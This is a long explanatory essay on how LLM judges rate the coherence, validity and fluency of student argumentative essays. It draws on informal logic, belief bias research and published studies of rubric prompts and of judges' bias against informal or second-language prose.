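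People can agree well on what counts as a contradiction, at least in artificial texts. Annotators for *LegalWiz* (2025) agreed in 96% of cases about self-contradictions in synthetic legal documents. A small set of essays marked by two teachers could therefore give a useful estimate of a judge's hits and false alarms.

Such a check would be valuable for the published student ratings. Given the students' averages for Q and validity, their coherence must have averaged about 0.72, so the judge must have reported contradictions in between 28% of their essays (if it gave all of those 0.0) and 56% (if it gave them all 0.5). GPT-4o's record suggests that some of these reports could be false alarms. The AI-written essays averaged almost 1.0 for coherence, so any false alarms were almost all in the students' essays.

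### When one fault lowers both ratings

Two of the three coherence checks overlap with the validity checks, because a reason that contradicts its claim also fails to support it, and evidence that contradicts a reason fails to support that reason. The procedure rates coherence and validity in separate calls, so the model can penalise the same fault twice.

Suppose an essay's only argument is that closing the centre would help the shops because they would sell less. Coherence and validity could both be 0.0, which would make Q 0. An irrelevant reason, like the mayor's bicycle, would leave Q at 0.5. One could defend this difference, since an irrelevant reason leaves the claim unsupported while a contradictory one counts against it.

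Treating one contradiction more severely than another is harder to defend. If an essay makes two well-supported claims that contradict each other, coherence may be 0.0 while validity stays at 1.0, so Q is 0.5. A contradiction between a claim and its reason can thus lower Q by twice as much as an equally serious one between two claims.

One remedy is to merge overlapping criteria. For *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for Russian-language models, five researchers compared all 231 pairs of 22 draft criteria. They merged any pair that at least three of the five considered correlated, which left 13 criteria. But merging coherence and validity would hide the difference between an essay that contradicts itself and one that gives weak reasons. It would be better to keep both ratings and have the judge quote the sentences behind any score below 1.0, so that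 a teacher could see when one sentence had lowered both.

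## Validity: when reasons support a claim and when they do not

An essay can avoid every contradiction and still give no good reason for its claim. The validity rating, the other half of Q, covers this fault. Inoshita and colleagues use "valid" much less strictly than logicians do, and a judge that applied the logicians' meaning would fail almost every essay.

### Deductive validity and weaker support

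A premise is a statement that an argument starts from, so an essay's reasons and evidence are both premises. In classical logic, an argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. The argument "No cars may enter the market square. Taxis are cars. So no taxis may enter the market square" is valid. The argument "All buses are fish. All fish can sing. So all buses can sing" is also valid, because if its absurd premises were true, its conclusion would have to be true. Logicians call a valid argument with true premises sound.

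Essay writers usually offer weaker support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* article describes several kinds. An inductive argument makes its conclusion probable, for example by moving from what happened in many towns to what will happen in another. A conductive argument combines reasons that would not settle the matter alone, such as noise, fumes and a good bus service as reasons for a car-free centre. An abductive argument infers whatever best explains the facts. For example, if asthma attacks fell while the centre was free of cars, a writer might infer that cleaner air was the cause because it explains the fall better than chance does.

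The conclusions of all these arguments could be false even if every premise were true, so none of the arguments is deductively valid. New information can also undermine them. For example, if the clinic that counted the asthma attacks was open for only half the month, the fall in its count is very weak evidence.

### Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency

Informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies everyday arguments, takes its best-known tests from Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair's 1977 textbook *Logical Self-Defense*, which requires an argument's premises to be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) includes these tests in a taxonomy of 15 dimensions of argument quality. There, a premise is acceptable if it is rational to believe it, and relevant if it counts for or against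 the conclusion. Premises are sufficient if together they make it rational to draw the conclusion. Acceptability takes the place of truth because readers often can't establish what is true.

A premise is relevant if it gives a claim some support, and premises are sufficient if they give it enough, so premises can't be sufficient without being relevant. In *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, Blair acknowledges criticism of all three tests but argues that they still have a place in much-modified roles.

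The validity checks by Inoshita and colleagues mostly concern relevance and sufficiency. The judge applies these two tests both to the support that reasons give claims and to the support that evidence gives reasons. Leaps are steps with insufficient support. None of the checks covers whether a premise is true. The checks match relevance and sufficiency only roughly, because some fallacies depend on unacceptable premises, and a judge might reasonably interpret "suitable" evidence as evidence from a trustworthy source.

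These tests could also make the descriptions of the three levels clearer. A judge could give 0.0 when the reasons are irrelevant to the main claim, 0.5 when they are relevant but insufficient, and 1.0 when they are sufficient. Most arguments by people would then probably get 0.5, because people seldom give irrelevant reasons but often give insufficient ones. Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts score 304 short arguments from debate websites as low, medium or high on each dimension. By majority, only 25 arguments scored low for relevance, while 172 scored low for sufficiency and 13 scored high for it. The average validity of the student essays, about 0.50, fits that pattern.

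### Four short arguments

The arguments below are invented, and the ratings follow the level descriptions just suggested.

*Every place without cars is silent. The market square will have no cars. So the square will be silent.* The first premise is false, since people talk and play music in places without cars. But the argument is deductively valid, which means the reasons fully support the claim, so validity is 1.0.

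*Forty towns like ours have closed their centres to cars, and noise fell in 38 of them. So noise will probably fall here too.* The evidence strongly supports the claim that noise will "probably" fall, so validity is again 1.0, even though the argument isn't deductively valid because this town could be another exception. If the writer had said "certainly", the evidence would not be enough, and 0.5 would be fairer. Inoshita and colleagues leave such qualifiers out of their scheme of an argument's parts, but a judge needs to consider them here.

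*The baker on the main street sold more bread during the week without cars. So closing the centre would help the shops.* The baker's sales are relevant, but they cover only one shop in one week, so validity is 0.5.

*The next town closed its high street without consulting residents. So our council need not consult them either.* This is the "two wrongs" fallacy. The other council's conduct is irrelevant to what this one owes its residents, so the argument scores 0.0 for validity.

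| Argument | Deductively valid | Acceptable premises | Relevant | Sufficient | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent square | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 1.0 |
| Forty towns | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.0 |
| One baker | No | Yes | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| The next town | No | Yes | No | No | 0.0 |

Real arguments often resemble the one about the baker. On one of the debate websites, a writer argued for banning plastic water bottles except in emergencies, because they pollute the land, hold only filtered tap water and earn big companies huge profits. All three experts gave this argument the top score for relevance but the middle score for sufficiency.

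The name of a fallacy can help a student understand a low rating, but a judge doesn't need the name to give that rating. According to the philosopher T. Edward Damer, whom Wachsmuth and colleagues follow, every fallacy violates at least one of the standards for a good argument. Philosophers have no agreed list of fallacies, and a judge that looks for them by their form can reject good reasoning. For example, this argument has the form of a fallacy called affirming the consequent: "If the closure cleaned the air, asthma attacks would fall. They fell. So the closure cleaned the air." It is also an abductive argument, a kind that doctors and scientists use constantly, and its strength depends on whether anything else could explain the fall.

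### Unstated premises

Nearly every argument leaves a premise unstated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "The murderer was very strong, so George cannot be the murderer", which assumes that George is not very strong. Someone who knows George will supply this premise without noticing, but for a stranger the argument contains a logical leap.

Any argument becomes deductively valid if the reader adds a premise of the form "if the reason, then the claim". For the argument from the mayor's bicycle, that premise is "if the mayor owns a bicycle, the centre should close to cars". Adding it makes the argument valid but no more convincing, because nobody would accept the premise. A judge has to supply some missing premises, or it would find leaps everywhere, but if it supplied all of them it would never find any.

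Philosophers often choose between possible missing premises by the principle of charity, picking the one that makes the argument most credible. This is usually the weakest premise that connects the reasons to the claim. The earlier example essay concludes from quieter streets that the shops will earn more. "Quiet streets always bring in more money" would connect the two, but it is false. A weaker premise, that these shops would gain more from the quiet than they would lose, is at least believable. But it adds little to the claim, so the judge still has to decide whether readers would accept it without evidence.

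That decision depends on readers' values as well as their knowledge. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a co-ordinator for an animal-welfare charity argued that the organiser of dog fights should go to prison because a minor penalty would not deter such crimes. The co-ordinator assumed that punishment should deter crime and that prison would do so more effectively. Readers who think punishment should make up for the harm done would see a gap in this argument that others would not.

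Experts can also disagree sharply about a missing premise. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares marks for answers to the Thai bar exam. One candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the legal provision that decided the case, an exception for people who act in good faith. One examiner counted this as an omission and gave the answer 1.0. Another considered the provision implicit and gave 7.0, and a third gave 8.0. Three LLM judges agreed much more closely, giving 5.5, 5.5 and 6.0, but their marks fell between two incompatible readings of the answer, and an exam board would have to choose one of those readings.

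The five-part scheme that Inoshita and colleagues use does not cover unstated premises, so it would be useful to have the judge write out the premise needed to fill each gap in the reasoning. A teacher could then decide whether the student should have stated it.

### Should a judge consider truth?

Nearly all systems of informal logic count acceptable premises as part of a good argument. An essay whose reasoning is perfect but whose premises are false gives readers no grounds for believing its claim, and a teacher might not want to give it full marks. Some philosophers disagree, including Hans Hansen, who has argued that informal logic, like classical logic, should ignore whether the premises are acceptable and assess only the step from them to the conclusion.

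There are practical reasons to follow Hansen when rating an essay's logic automatically. As with coherence, a rating that included truth would partly measure general knowledge, and a judge often can't check the facts. For example, a judge can't learn from the essay whether the local clinic saw fewer asthma attacks. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, note that some qualities, such as how a writer arranges an argument, are likely to show in its language, while acceptability depends on knowledge of the topic.

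People can have the same difficulty. Peczuh, Ashok Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM-supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills*, asked graduate students to grade essays by school students without the source material that some of the writers had used. The first four graders agreed less about whether students relied on facts or opinions than about any of the other five skills, generally because they couldn't check the sources. Three graders who joined later matched the first group's grades well on this skill, so missing sources need not prevent agreement.

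A judge can't ignore truth completely, however. To decide whether an unstated premise is obvious, it must consider whether readers would believe it. Predictions cause a similar problem. Suppose an essay warns that if the council closes the centre to cars, it will ban them from the suburbs next, and soon nobody will be able to own one. If a judge accepts both predictions, they are a strong reason to leave the centre open. The argument is still a slippery slope fallacy, because the essay gives no reason to expect one ban to lead to the next.

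A workable rule would be to accept the facts a writer offers as evidence, but to treat predictions as claims that need their own support. Anyone who also wants to rate truth can do so separately, using reliable sources.

### How other prompts deal with truth and gaps

Other researchers have published their full prompts for judging logic, and these differ on both questions. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues studied whether LLM judges favour their own answers. One of their ratings, "logical robustness", covers whether the arguments in an answer follow from one another. The prompt tells the judge to consider contradictions, gaps, errors and whether the reasoning is sound "given the premises". It also states that factual correctness is a separate matter. The judge explains its view and then picks one of five labels, from "Not at all" to "Yes".

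This one label covers both contradictions and weak support, which Inoshita and colleagues rate separately. The instructions for human raters explain its middle level, "Neutral/mixed", as being unable to tell whether the reasoning is correct. This level therefore records the rater's doubt, whereas 0.5 in the procedure for student essays means that an argument is partly defective. The prompt for the LLM judges lists the labels without these explanations.

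*Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) describes a writing tool that checks one link between evidence and claim at a time. The model must assume that the evidence is true, reason step by step, and then answer "valid" or "invalid". It also describes what the evidence would need in order to support the claim, which often means naming the missing premise. The model performed worse when it had to extract the argument and evaluate it in a single step.

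The weakness of this prompt is that it tells the model to report validity "strictly" and offers no middle answer, so a model that took it literally would reject the argument about the forty towns. Checking each link on its own can also flag gaps that don't exist. One of the seven people who tried the tool complained that it had asked about something the next sentences answered.

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, score logical consistency from 0 to 4, to one decimal place. A direct contradiction or a major fallacy limits the score to 0.9. An answer that leaves out crucial steps scores between 1.0 and 1.9, and one that relies on unstated or unjustified assumptions scores between 2.0 and 2.9. Only an argument with every step explicit and justified earns 4.0. By this standard, most good essays would lose marks for leaving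 out premises that every reader can supply.

The same rubric requires reasoning to be "sound", which in logic includes having true premises, although another judge in the system already scores truthfulness. It also mentions ideas "connecting smoothly" and flaws that detract from an answer's "polish", so style can affect the logic score. Sprejer and colleagues used ratings from LLMs playing various characters as their standard and did not test the rubric against human ratings.

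| Prompt | What it rates | Scale | Truth of premises | Unstated premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoshita and colleagues | Whole essay | 0, 0.5 or 1 | Not among the checks | Count as leaps unless obvious |
| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Whole answer | Five labels | Excluded | Can count as gaps |
| Hugenroth and colleagues | One link at a time | Valid or invalid | Assumed | Model describes what is missing |
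| Sprejer and colleagues | Whole answer | 0 to 4, in tenths | Included through "sound" | Lower the score |

Judges that follow the prompts of Spiliopoulou and colleagues or Hugenroth and colleagues should pass the argument about the silent square, while a judge that follows the rubric of Sprejer and colleagues could mark it down for its false premise. A score for "logic" is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt that produced it.

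### How well models judge support

The study by Peczuh and colleagues comes closest to testing the validity rating on real student work. They used 500 argumentative essays by American students aged roughly 11 to 18. Seven trained graduate students graded the essays for six skills, each on a five-level scale. GPT-5 graded the same essays from the written criteria, with or without examples. The researchers also trained two smaller models on part of the human grades and tested them on the rest.

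The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa but works with any number of raters. Across all the skills, GPT-5 reached 0.49 without examples and 0.54 with three examples of each level. A trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored highest, at 0.61. For their human graders, the researchers had set the minimum acceptable figure at 0.6, below the usual 0.8.

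Results for separate skills are available only for the trained Llama model, and its results for logic were well below its overall figure. Graders judged how well an essay avoided logical fallacies by whether it contained more fallacies or more evidence. On this skill, the model's alpha was 0.41, compared with 0.79 among the first four human graders. For drawing specific conclusions, the figures were 0.38 and 0.75. The human figures are rough estimates of what careful people can achieve, because they come from only ten essays, which the graders marked after training and discussing earlier disagreements.

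The model also did badly at grading how students evaluated the strength of their evidence, with an alpha of 0.23 compared with 0.68 for people. Its grade matched the human one for 77% of essays, but mostly because it gave the most common grade, which the human graders had given to 73% of essays. A model can therefore match most human grades while barely distinguishing one essay from another. Evaluating the strength of evidence also differs from validity, since a student could give excellent evidence without discussing how strong it was.

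The model graded an essay about American elections too low because it concentrated on complaints that the system was unfair and gave too little weight to the evidence. It graded an essay about exploring Venus too high because it gave too much weight to the many cited facts and missed contradictions in the conclusion. Only the human graders had definitions of specific fallacies to refer to. Adding these definitions to a judge's prompt would be an easy improvement to test.

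Detailed criteria matter most when a model grades a skill it was not trained on. Peczuh and colleagues also trained Llama on some skills and tested it on others. When the prompt described every level, Llama's alpha was 0.42 overall and 0.30 for the skills of logical reasoning. Without the descriptions, the overall alpha was close to zero. Models used by prompting alone, such as GPT-5, do better on unfamiliar skills, but the Llama result is still a reason to describe "partial problems" and "serious defects" in more than two words.

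Models do much better with simple, isolated steps. Hugenroth and colleagues tested their validity prompt on 100 pairs of short sentences, asking whether the first sentence supported the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right for 87% of pairs and GPT-4.1 for 93%, but in such a small test the difference could easily be due to chance. An essay is very different from a pair like "A man is asleep on a bench" and "A man is outdoors", because the judge must first find the reasons and then decide whether several of them together are enough.

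People often disagree about these questions too. Three experts scored arguments for Wachsmuth and colleagues, using guidelines that the researchers had revised after a trial. Even so, the two who agreed most reached an alpha of only 0.44 for sufficiency and 0.47 for relevance. All three gave the same score to 37% of arguments for sufficiency and 33% for relevance. At least two gave the same score to more than 90% of arguments, but with three raters and three levels, random scoring would produce that result 78% of the time.

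For logical robustness, the three human raters in *Play Favorites* all agreed on 87% of answers, yet alpha was only 0.14, probably because most of the answers, which came from LLMs, were logical enough to get the same high rating. If three raters each gave the top label to 95% of answers at random, all three would agree about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). LLM judges also tended to agree less with people on the qualities that people disagreed about.

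These studies used different texts and scales, so their figures don't provide a single human standard for judging support. They do suggest that a teacher who wants to test a judge should have at least two people mark the same essays independently. If their validity ratings barely agree, a judge's failure to match one person's ratings is only weak evidence against the judge.

### Arguments with believable conclusions

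People tend to accept a bad argument if they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. "All buses are vehicles. Some vehicles are red. So some buses are red" may sound convincing, but it is invalid because the red vehicles might all be fire engines. Replacing "are red" with "have wings" keeps the same form and makes the fault obvious. In the experiments reported in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983), people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones.

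Language models can make the same mistake. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave several models logic problems of this kind in *Language Models, like Humans, Show Content Effects on Reasoning Tasks*. Like people, the models judged validity more accurately when the correct answer matched how believable the conclusion was. Those models are now old, and the problems were much shorter than essays, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a current model judging essays.

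In essay grading, belief bias would favour students who defend familiar opinions. Consistent with this, Inoshita and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (−0.67) between Q and how unusual an essay's claims were. But the AI-written essays combined high Q with common claims, which may account for much of the correlation. Unusual claims also need more explanation, because readers can't supply the missing premises themselves, so a lower validity rating may sometimes be fair.

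A teacher could test for belief bias by giving a judge pairs of short essays that use the same reasoning, one to support a popular conclusion and the other an unpopular one. For example, the teacher could pair "One baker sold more during the trial, so the closure helps shops" with "One baker sold less during the trial, so the closure harms shops". Both rely on evidence from a single shop, so they deserve the same rating.

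## Fluency and the argument for leaving it out

A believable conclusion can make weak reasoning look better than it is, and smooth prose may do the same. Inoshita and colleagues tell the judge to ignore fluency mainly because language models write fluently and would score higher if fluency counted. That reason is weaker than it seems, and there are two better ones that are unrelated to AI.

### Two meanings of fluency

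In text evaluation, fluency means how grammatical, natural and smooth the sentences are, regardless of their content. "Buses run every ten minutes" is fluent even if the buses run once an hour. "Bus are run each ten minute" is not fluent, although readers can still understand it.

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) turned a similar definition into a prompt in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They were studying post-training, the later stage of training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, and had found a way to make an assistant's style less recognisable. They used the prompt to check whether its texts still read well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared two texts at a time and rated each from 1 to 5. A text gets a 5 if nothing makes the reader pause, a 3 if the reader has to slow down or reread in places, and a 1 if it is so garbled that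 it is very hard to read. A few slips that a reader can pass over should usually lower the score by only one point.

This prompt is almost the reverse of the one for logic, because it excludes content from a rating of fluency. The judge must ignore whether a text is relevant, accurate, persuasive or deep, and must not mark it down for "false, implausible, or unsupported claims". The argument that all buses can sing because they are fish would therefore get full marks. Plain or informal prose can get full marks too, because the judge doesn't reward an academic tone.

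Ratings of fluency and coherence can still overlap. Anand and colleagues count coherent flow between sentences as part of fluency, and a text loses marks if the reader suddenly can't follow it. An essay that calls the town centre silent and then complains about the noise there might lose marks on both.

Psychologists use the word differently. Processing fluency is the ease a person experiences in a mental operation, such as reading a sentence or recalling a name. *Processing Fluency in Education* (Reber and Greifeneder, 2017) distinguishes several kinds, including perceptual fluency, which depends on things like clear print, and conceptual fluency, which depends on how well the content fits together and matches what the reader already knows. Grammatical prose is usually easier to process, but grammar and ease of processing can change independently.

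| Change | Fluency of the text | Processing fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the grammar | Rises | Usually rises |
| Print the essay in pale yellow | Stays the same | Falls |
| Choose a reader who knows the topic | Stays the same | Usually rises |

### The argument, premise by premise

The case that Inoshita and colleagues make for the exclusion comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Text from language models is generally fluent.
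2. A score that counts fluency would therefore favour this text.
3. The purpose of the score is to assess the writer's thinking.
4. So the score should leave fluency out.

Premise 1 is almost certainly true of current models, though the paper doesn't test it on its own essays. The AI essays were also not typical model prose, because the models imitated three student essays at a time, at high temperatures, and only about a tenth of the output was kept after filtering, which included matching it statistically to student writing. Their advantage in fluency may therefore have been smaller than usual, but the student writing had enough errors to make a large advantage possible. The essay that the paper presents as highly original starts sentences in lower case and writes "everyday" as two words in "the every day stress of being on a highway".

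In a study by Anand and colleagues, one of the researchers rated the fluency of 20 pairs of texts on a five-point scale, without knowing which model had written which. Texts from the chat assistants scored 0.86 points higher than texts from the base models. This suggests that post-training makes prose more fluent, but the comparison used only one rater and 20 pairs, and it did not include human writing. Assistants can also write awkwardly; a small one wrote that labor unions "have been around for long".

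Premise 2 is less secure. The AI-written essays already score almost 1.0 for logic, so a fluency rating could hardly raise their average. It would widen their lead only if the students did worse at fluency than at logic. Suppose fluency became a third rating from 0 to 1, weighted equally with coherence and validity, and the AI essays all got 1. The students average 0.61 without fluency, so they are 0.39 behind. If their fluency averaged 0.4, their overall average would fall to 0.54 and the gap would grow to 0.46. If their fluency averaged 0.8, it would rise to 0.67 and the gap would shrink to 0.33. The paper gives no fluency ratings for the students, so either outcome is possible.

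The premise holds better for AI text with bad reasoning. If an essay scores 0.5 for both coherence and validity, adding a perfect fluency score of 1 would raise its average from 0.5 to 0.67. Any fluent writer would get the same increase, but with a chatbot everyone can get it.

Premise 3 states the paper's own aim. Inoshita and colleagues believe that teachers set essays to make students think critically, form original views, look for evidence and answer objections, not to have them produce well-formed text. Some teachers have other aims, but a score for logic alone fits the aim described here.

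Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because fluency might still belong in the score if it were part of good thinking. A validity judge should look for this kind of gap, and there are two obvious ways to fill it.

One possible reason to leave out fluency, that a score should exclude anything that favours AI text, would also rule out coherence and validity, because AI-written essays score near the top for logic too. Q would then have nothing left to measure. Teachers would also have to drop another criterion whenever models got better at something.

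The argument works better with the added premise that a score should leave out anything that isn't part of the thinking it assesses. This premise excludes fluency but not logic, however well AI does at either. But it also makes premises 1 and 2 unnecessary. If fluency isn't part of that thinking, a grader of logic should have ignored it in 1966 too, when no computer could write an essay.

AI makes it more urgent to leave fluency out of the score. Fluency used to be a rough sign that a student could reason, and e-rater benefited from this. It is a much weaker sign when a student can get smooth prose from a chatbot. But leaving fluency out doesn't stop students from getting their reasoning from the chatbot too.

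### Second-language writers

Fluency is irrelevant to what a logic rating is meant to measure, which is reason enough to leave it out. Leaving it out matters most for people writing in a second language. Suppose one student writes, "Since buses run every ten minutes, people without cars can still reach the shops." Another writes, "Bus come each ten minute, so people with no car can still reach shop." They give the same reason for the same claim, so they deserve the same rating for logic. If fluency counted, the second student would lose marks for having less practice in English, and the teacher could not tell from the score whether that student can argue.

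Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues, in *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs*, reviewed 46 studies, published between 2022 and 2025, in which LLMs scored argumentative essays. The studies used 29 collections of essays, 19 of which included work by non-native speakers of English. Eight studies found that the LLM's performance varied with the writers' proficiency in English, and only one found that it didn't. A model could perform worse on less proficient writers by marking them too low, or by making more errors in both directions. The reviewers raise the concern that grammatical errors, which are common among non-native writers, unfairly lower scores. Only one study systematically compared writers with different first languages, and it found differences.

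The marking criteria in these collections mostly reward language and organisation. Favero and colleagues found 82 differently named traits and sorted them using a theory of argument quality, with some traits falling into more than one category. On average, 86% of a collection's traits concerned rhetorical effectiveness, which includes clear language, style and organisation. Only 5% concerned logical cogency, or whether the premises and reasoning support the conclusion. Every collection with separate traits had some for clarity, such as grammar or vocabulary, and some for the essay's arrangement.

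The review reports high agreement between LLMs and human graders of argumentative essays in many studies, but five studies also found that LLM scores tended to follow surface features of the language more than the quality of the argument. An LLM can therefore agree closely with human graders even if the agreement is mostly about language.

Favero and colleagues offer two explanations for the imbalance. Many collections come from language teaching, where students study grammar and vocabulary. Language is also easier to annotate and measure than reasoning. Neither explanation justifies counting fluency in a score for logic.

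Leaving fluency out would also give second-language writers one less reason to have a chatbot rewrite their essays. If the judge actually ignored fluency, correcting only the grammar would not change its assessment of an essay.

### How easy reading affects judgement

The other argument is that ease of reading can affect what people believe. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read on the white background, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged statements true more often when the colour was easy to read, although colour has no bearing on whether a statement is true.

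The effect was small, with a Cohen's d of about 0.13. Repeating a statement has a larger effect on whether people believe it, with a d of about 0.49. *Processing of veracity cues* also points out that there is much less research on perceptual fluency than on repetition.

According to Reber and Greifeneder, one explanation is that people treat ease as information. A statement they have met before is easier to process, so when a statement feels easy, they infer that it is familiar and probably true. This inference can be wrong when the ease has another source, such as the colour of the letters. People judge themselves in a similar way. In a 1991 study, participants recalled either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those who recalled six rated themselves as more assertive, apparently because six examples were easier to recall.

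Ease of reading is sometimes a useful guide to truth and logic. If people hear true statements more often than false ones, familiar statements will more often be true. A coherent argument is also easier to follow, so some of the ease of reading a good essay comes from its logic. A grader would need to discount only the ease that comes from the prose, but it is hard to tell the two kinds apart by feel.

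The wording of a statement can have the same effect as its colour. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a review of 40 articles, includes an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh in which people judged rhyming sayings more accurate than ones that did not rhyme. Rhyme is closer than colour to the fluency of an essay because it is a feature of the text itself.

Research on handwriting is even closer to grading. *On Writing Legibly* reports three experiments in which people rated essays more highly when the handwriting was legible, and links this to how easily readers could process the writing. It also reports that people can correct for the bias.

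Whether graders make that correction may depend on what they consider fair. In *The effect of variations in handwriting and print on evaluation*, 53 teachers graded compositions that impartial experts had marked at 80%. The copies differed in legibility, writing tool and decoration, such as colour or underlining. The teachers' grades reflected only the differences they thought relevant and fair to consider. This supports telling graders explicitly what to ignore, since a teacher who sees neat writing as a sign of effort may otherwise reward it.

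Spelling mistakes, like bad handwriting, can make a reader stop to work out a word. They may also lower a mark through a halo effect, in which an impression of one quality affects ratings of others. A grader who sees "enviroment" three times may decide that the writer is careless and expect careless reasoning too. One could separate the halo effect from the effect of slower reading by giving some graders an essay with spelling mistakes and others a correctly spelled but badly printed copy. Both versions would slow the reader down, but only the mistakes would make the writer seem careless.

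A teacher shouldn't rely on awkward prose to make grading more careful, because the evidence that difficult reading makes people think harder is mixed. In a 2007 experiment, people were better at avoiding tempting wrong answers when a problem was in a hard-to-read font. Later attempts to repeat that result succeeded only with certain groups of people or failed entirely, although Reber and Greifeneder cite other experiments that support the general idea.

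These experiments measured belief in single statements or overall ratings of essays. None asked people whether an essay's reasons supported its claims. Ease of reading plausibly affects ratings of logic too, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

Evidence about people may not apply to language models, because processing fluency is something a person experiences and a model may have nothing like it. A model could still favour smooth prose, for example because it learned from texts and human ratings in which good writing and good reasoning usually go together. The risk is real whatever the mechanism, since Favero and colleagues list two studies that found halo effects in LLM scoring.

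If smooth prose affects graders without their noticing, removing fluency from the criteria won't be enough to keep it out of the score. A teacher could also correct the spelling and grammar of every essay before anyone rates its logic. But corrections can change an argument, especially when the original is hard to understand.

### When poor prose hides the argument

The strictest version of the exclusion, in which a judge pays no attention to language at all, is impossible. Words such as "because", "although" and "unless" state how one claim bears on another, and the grammar of a sentence shows which claims they connect. If the prose is poor enough, nobody can tell what the argument is. Take this invented sentence from an essay about closing a street to cars:

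> Street close in May shops sell more not because people come by bus.

The writer may mean that the shops sold more, but for some reason other than the buses. Or the writer may mean that they didn't sell more, because people who come by bus buy only what they can carry. The first reading favours the closure, and the second counts against it. A judge needs to know which claim the writer is making to decide whether the reason supports it.

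By contrast, "When street was close in May, shops sell more because people come by bus" has several mistakes but only one plausible meaning. A workable rule would be to consider a mistake only if readers would disagree about what the writer meant.

The principle of charity can help with unclear sentences, since the rest of the essay may make one reading much more likely. But a judge that is too charitable will supply an argument the student didn't make. When two readings remain plausible, the judge should report both and leave the passage for a teacher. A validity rating of 0.0 would be misleading, because the reasoning may not be at fault. A teacher could also use a fluency rating to find these essays. On Anand and colleagues' scale, an essay rated 1 or 2 is hard to read throughout, so a person should check its logic.

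A wrong connective can be harder to spot than bad grammar. Someone who confuses "because" with "so" may write "the council closed the street because noise fell" when they mean that the closure reduced the noise. The sentence is fluent but reverses cause and effect. A judge should rate the essay as written unless the context makes the slip obvious.

Connectives can also suggest support that isn't there. "The mayor owns a bicycle. It is therefore clear that the centre should close to cars" is grammatical and smooth, but "therefore" doesn't make the first sentence support the second. A judge needs to read connectives to find out what the writer is claiming, then decide independently whether the claim follows.

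### A separate score for fluency

A writing course that teaches fluency should grade it, because people learning English need to know whether their sentences are correct and natural. Grading fluency is a problem only when a single score covers both language and logic.

Suppose a student has a Q of 1.0 but gets 2 out of 5 for fluency, and a classmate has a Q of 0.25 and gets 5 out of 5 for fluency. If the teacher converts the fluency ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, they become 0.25 and 1.0, and both students average 0.625. Separate scores would show that the first student needs help with English and the second with arguing.

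Anand and colleagues offer a useful way to score fluency and relevance separately. They used a different prompt for each quality and instructed the judge to disregard the other. They also ran every comparison twice, reversing the order of the texts, in case the judge favoured whichever came first. A teacher would have to adapt the fluency prompt to rate one essay at a time and then check its ratings against human ones, since the researchers' own human check used a single rater.

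When a teacher wants to measure fluency, it can't be left out of the score, so AI's advantage matters far more than it does in choosing what to count as logic. A student who submits a chatbot's prose will get a high mark that doesn't measure their own English. To grade fluency fairly, the teacher would need writing that the student produced without such help, for example in a supervised classroom.

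## Whether a judge can be made to ignore fluency

Inoshita and colleagues leave fluency out of their criteria and tell the model not to evaluate it. Neither step guarantees that two essays with the same reasoning will get the same rating when one is better written. Published tests have produced conflicting results on whether judges can ignore style, though the differences are smaller than the headline figures suggest.

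### Leaving a criterion out and removing its influence

A driving examiner's form has no box for the candidate's clothes, but the examiner might still pass smartly dressed candidates more often. A reminder to ignore clothes might help. To find out, someone would have to compare candidates who drive equally well but dress differently.

A rubric that leaves out fluency awards no points for it, but fluency can still affect the score. It has no influence if the score stays the same when only the prose changes. Chehbouni and colleagues discuss such influence as a problem of discriminant validity, which a measure lacks if its scores partly reflect some other quality. They cite evidence that LLM judges often confuse qualities as different as fluency and relevance.

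A judge's explanation may not reveal that fluency affected the score. It might call a reason "poorly developed" when only the grammar is wrong. A more reliable check is to give the judge the same argument in different prose and compare the scores.

### Two models that marked down informal essays

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw made this comparison in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), using an instruction much like the one for student essays. They wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each on mathematics, Python programming and argumentative essay topics. They then reworded each answer in three ways, by adding grammar and spelling mistakes, by making it informal, and by imitating the phrasing of a second-language writer. One informal mathematics answer ends "just divide by 2 and boom x = 4".

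Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, graded all 240 answers from 1 to 10. The prompt included instructions not to penalise grammar, spelling, punctuation or writing style, and separately not to penalise informal language or non-standard English, but the essays still lost marks.

| Rewording of the essays | Points lost, Llama 3.3 | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in grammar and spelling | 0.60 (d = 1.19) | 0.30 (d = 0.64) |
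| Second-language phrasing | 1.35 (d = 2.30) | 0.90 (d = 2.92) |
| Informal language | 1.90 (d = 4.25) | 1.20 (d = 2.29) |

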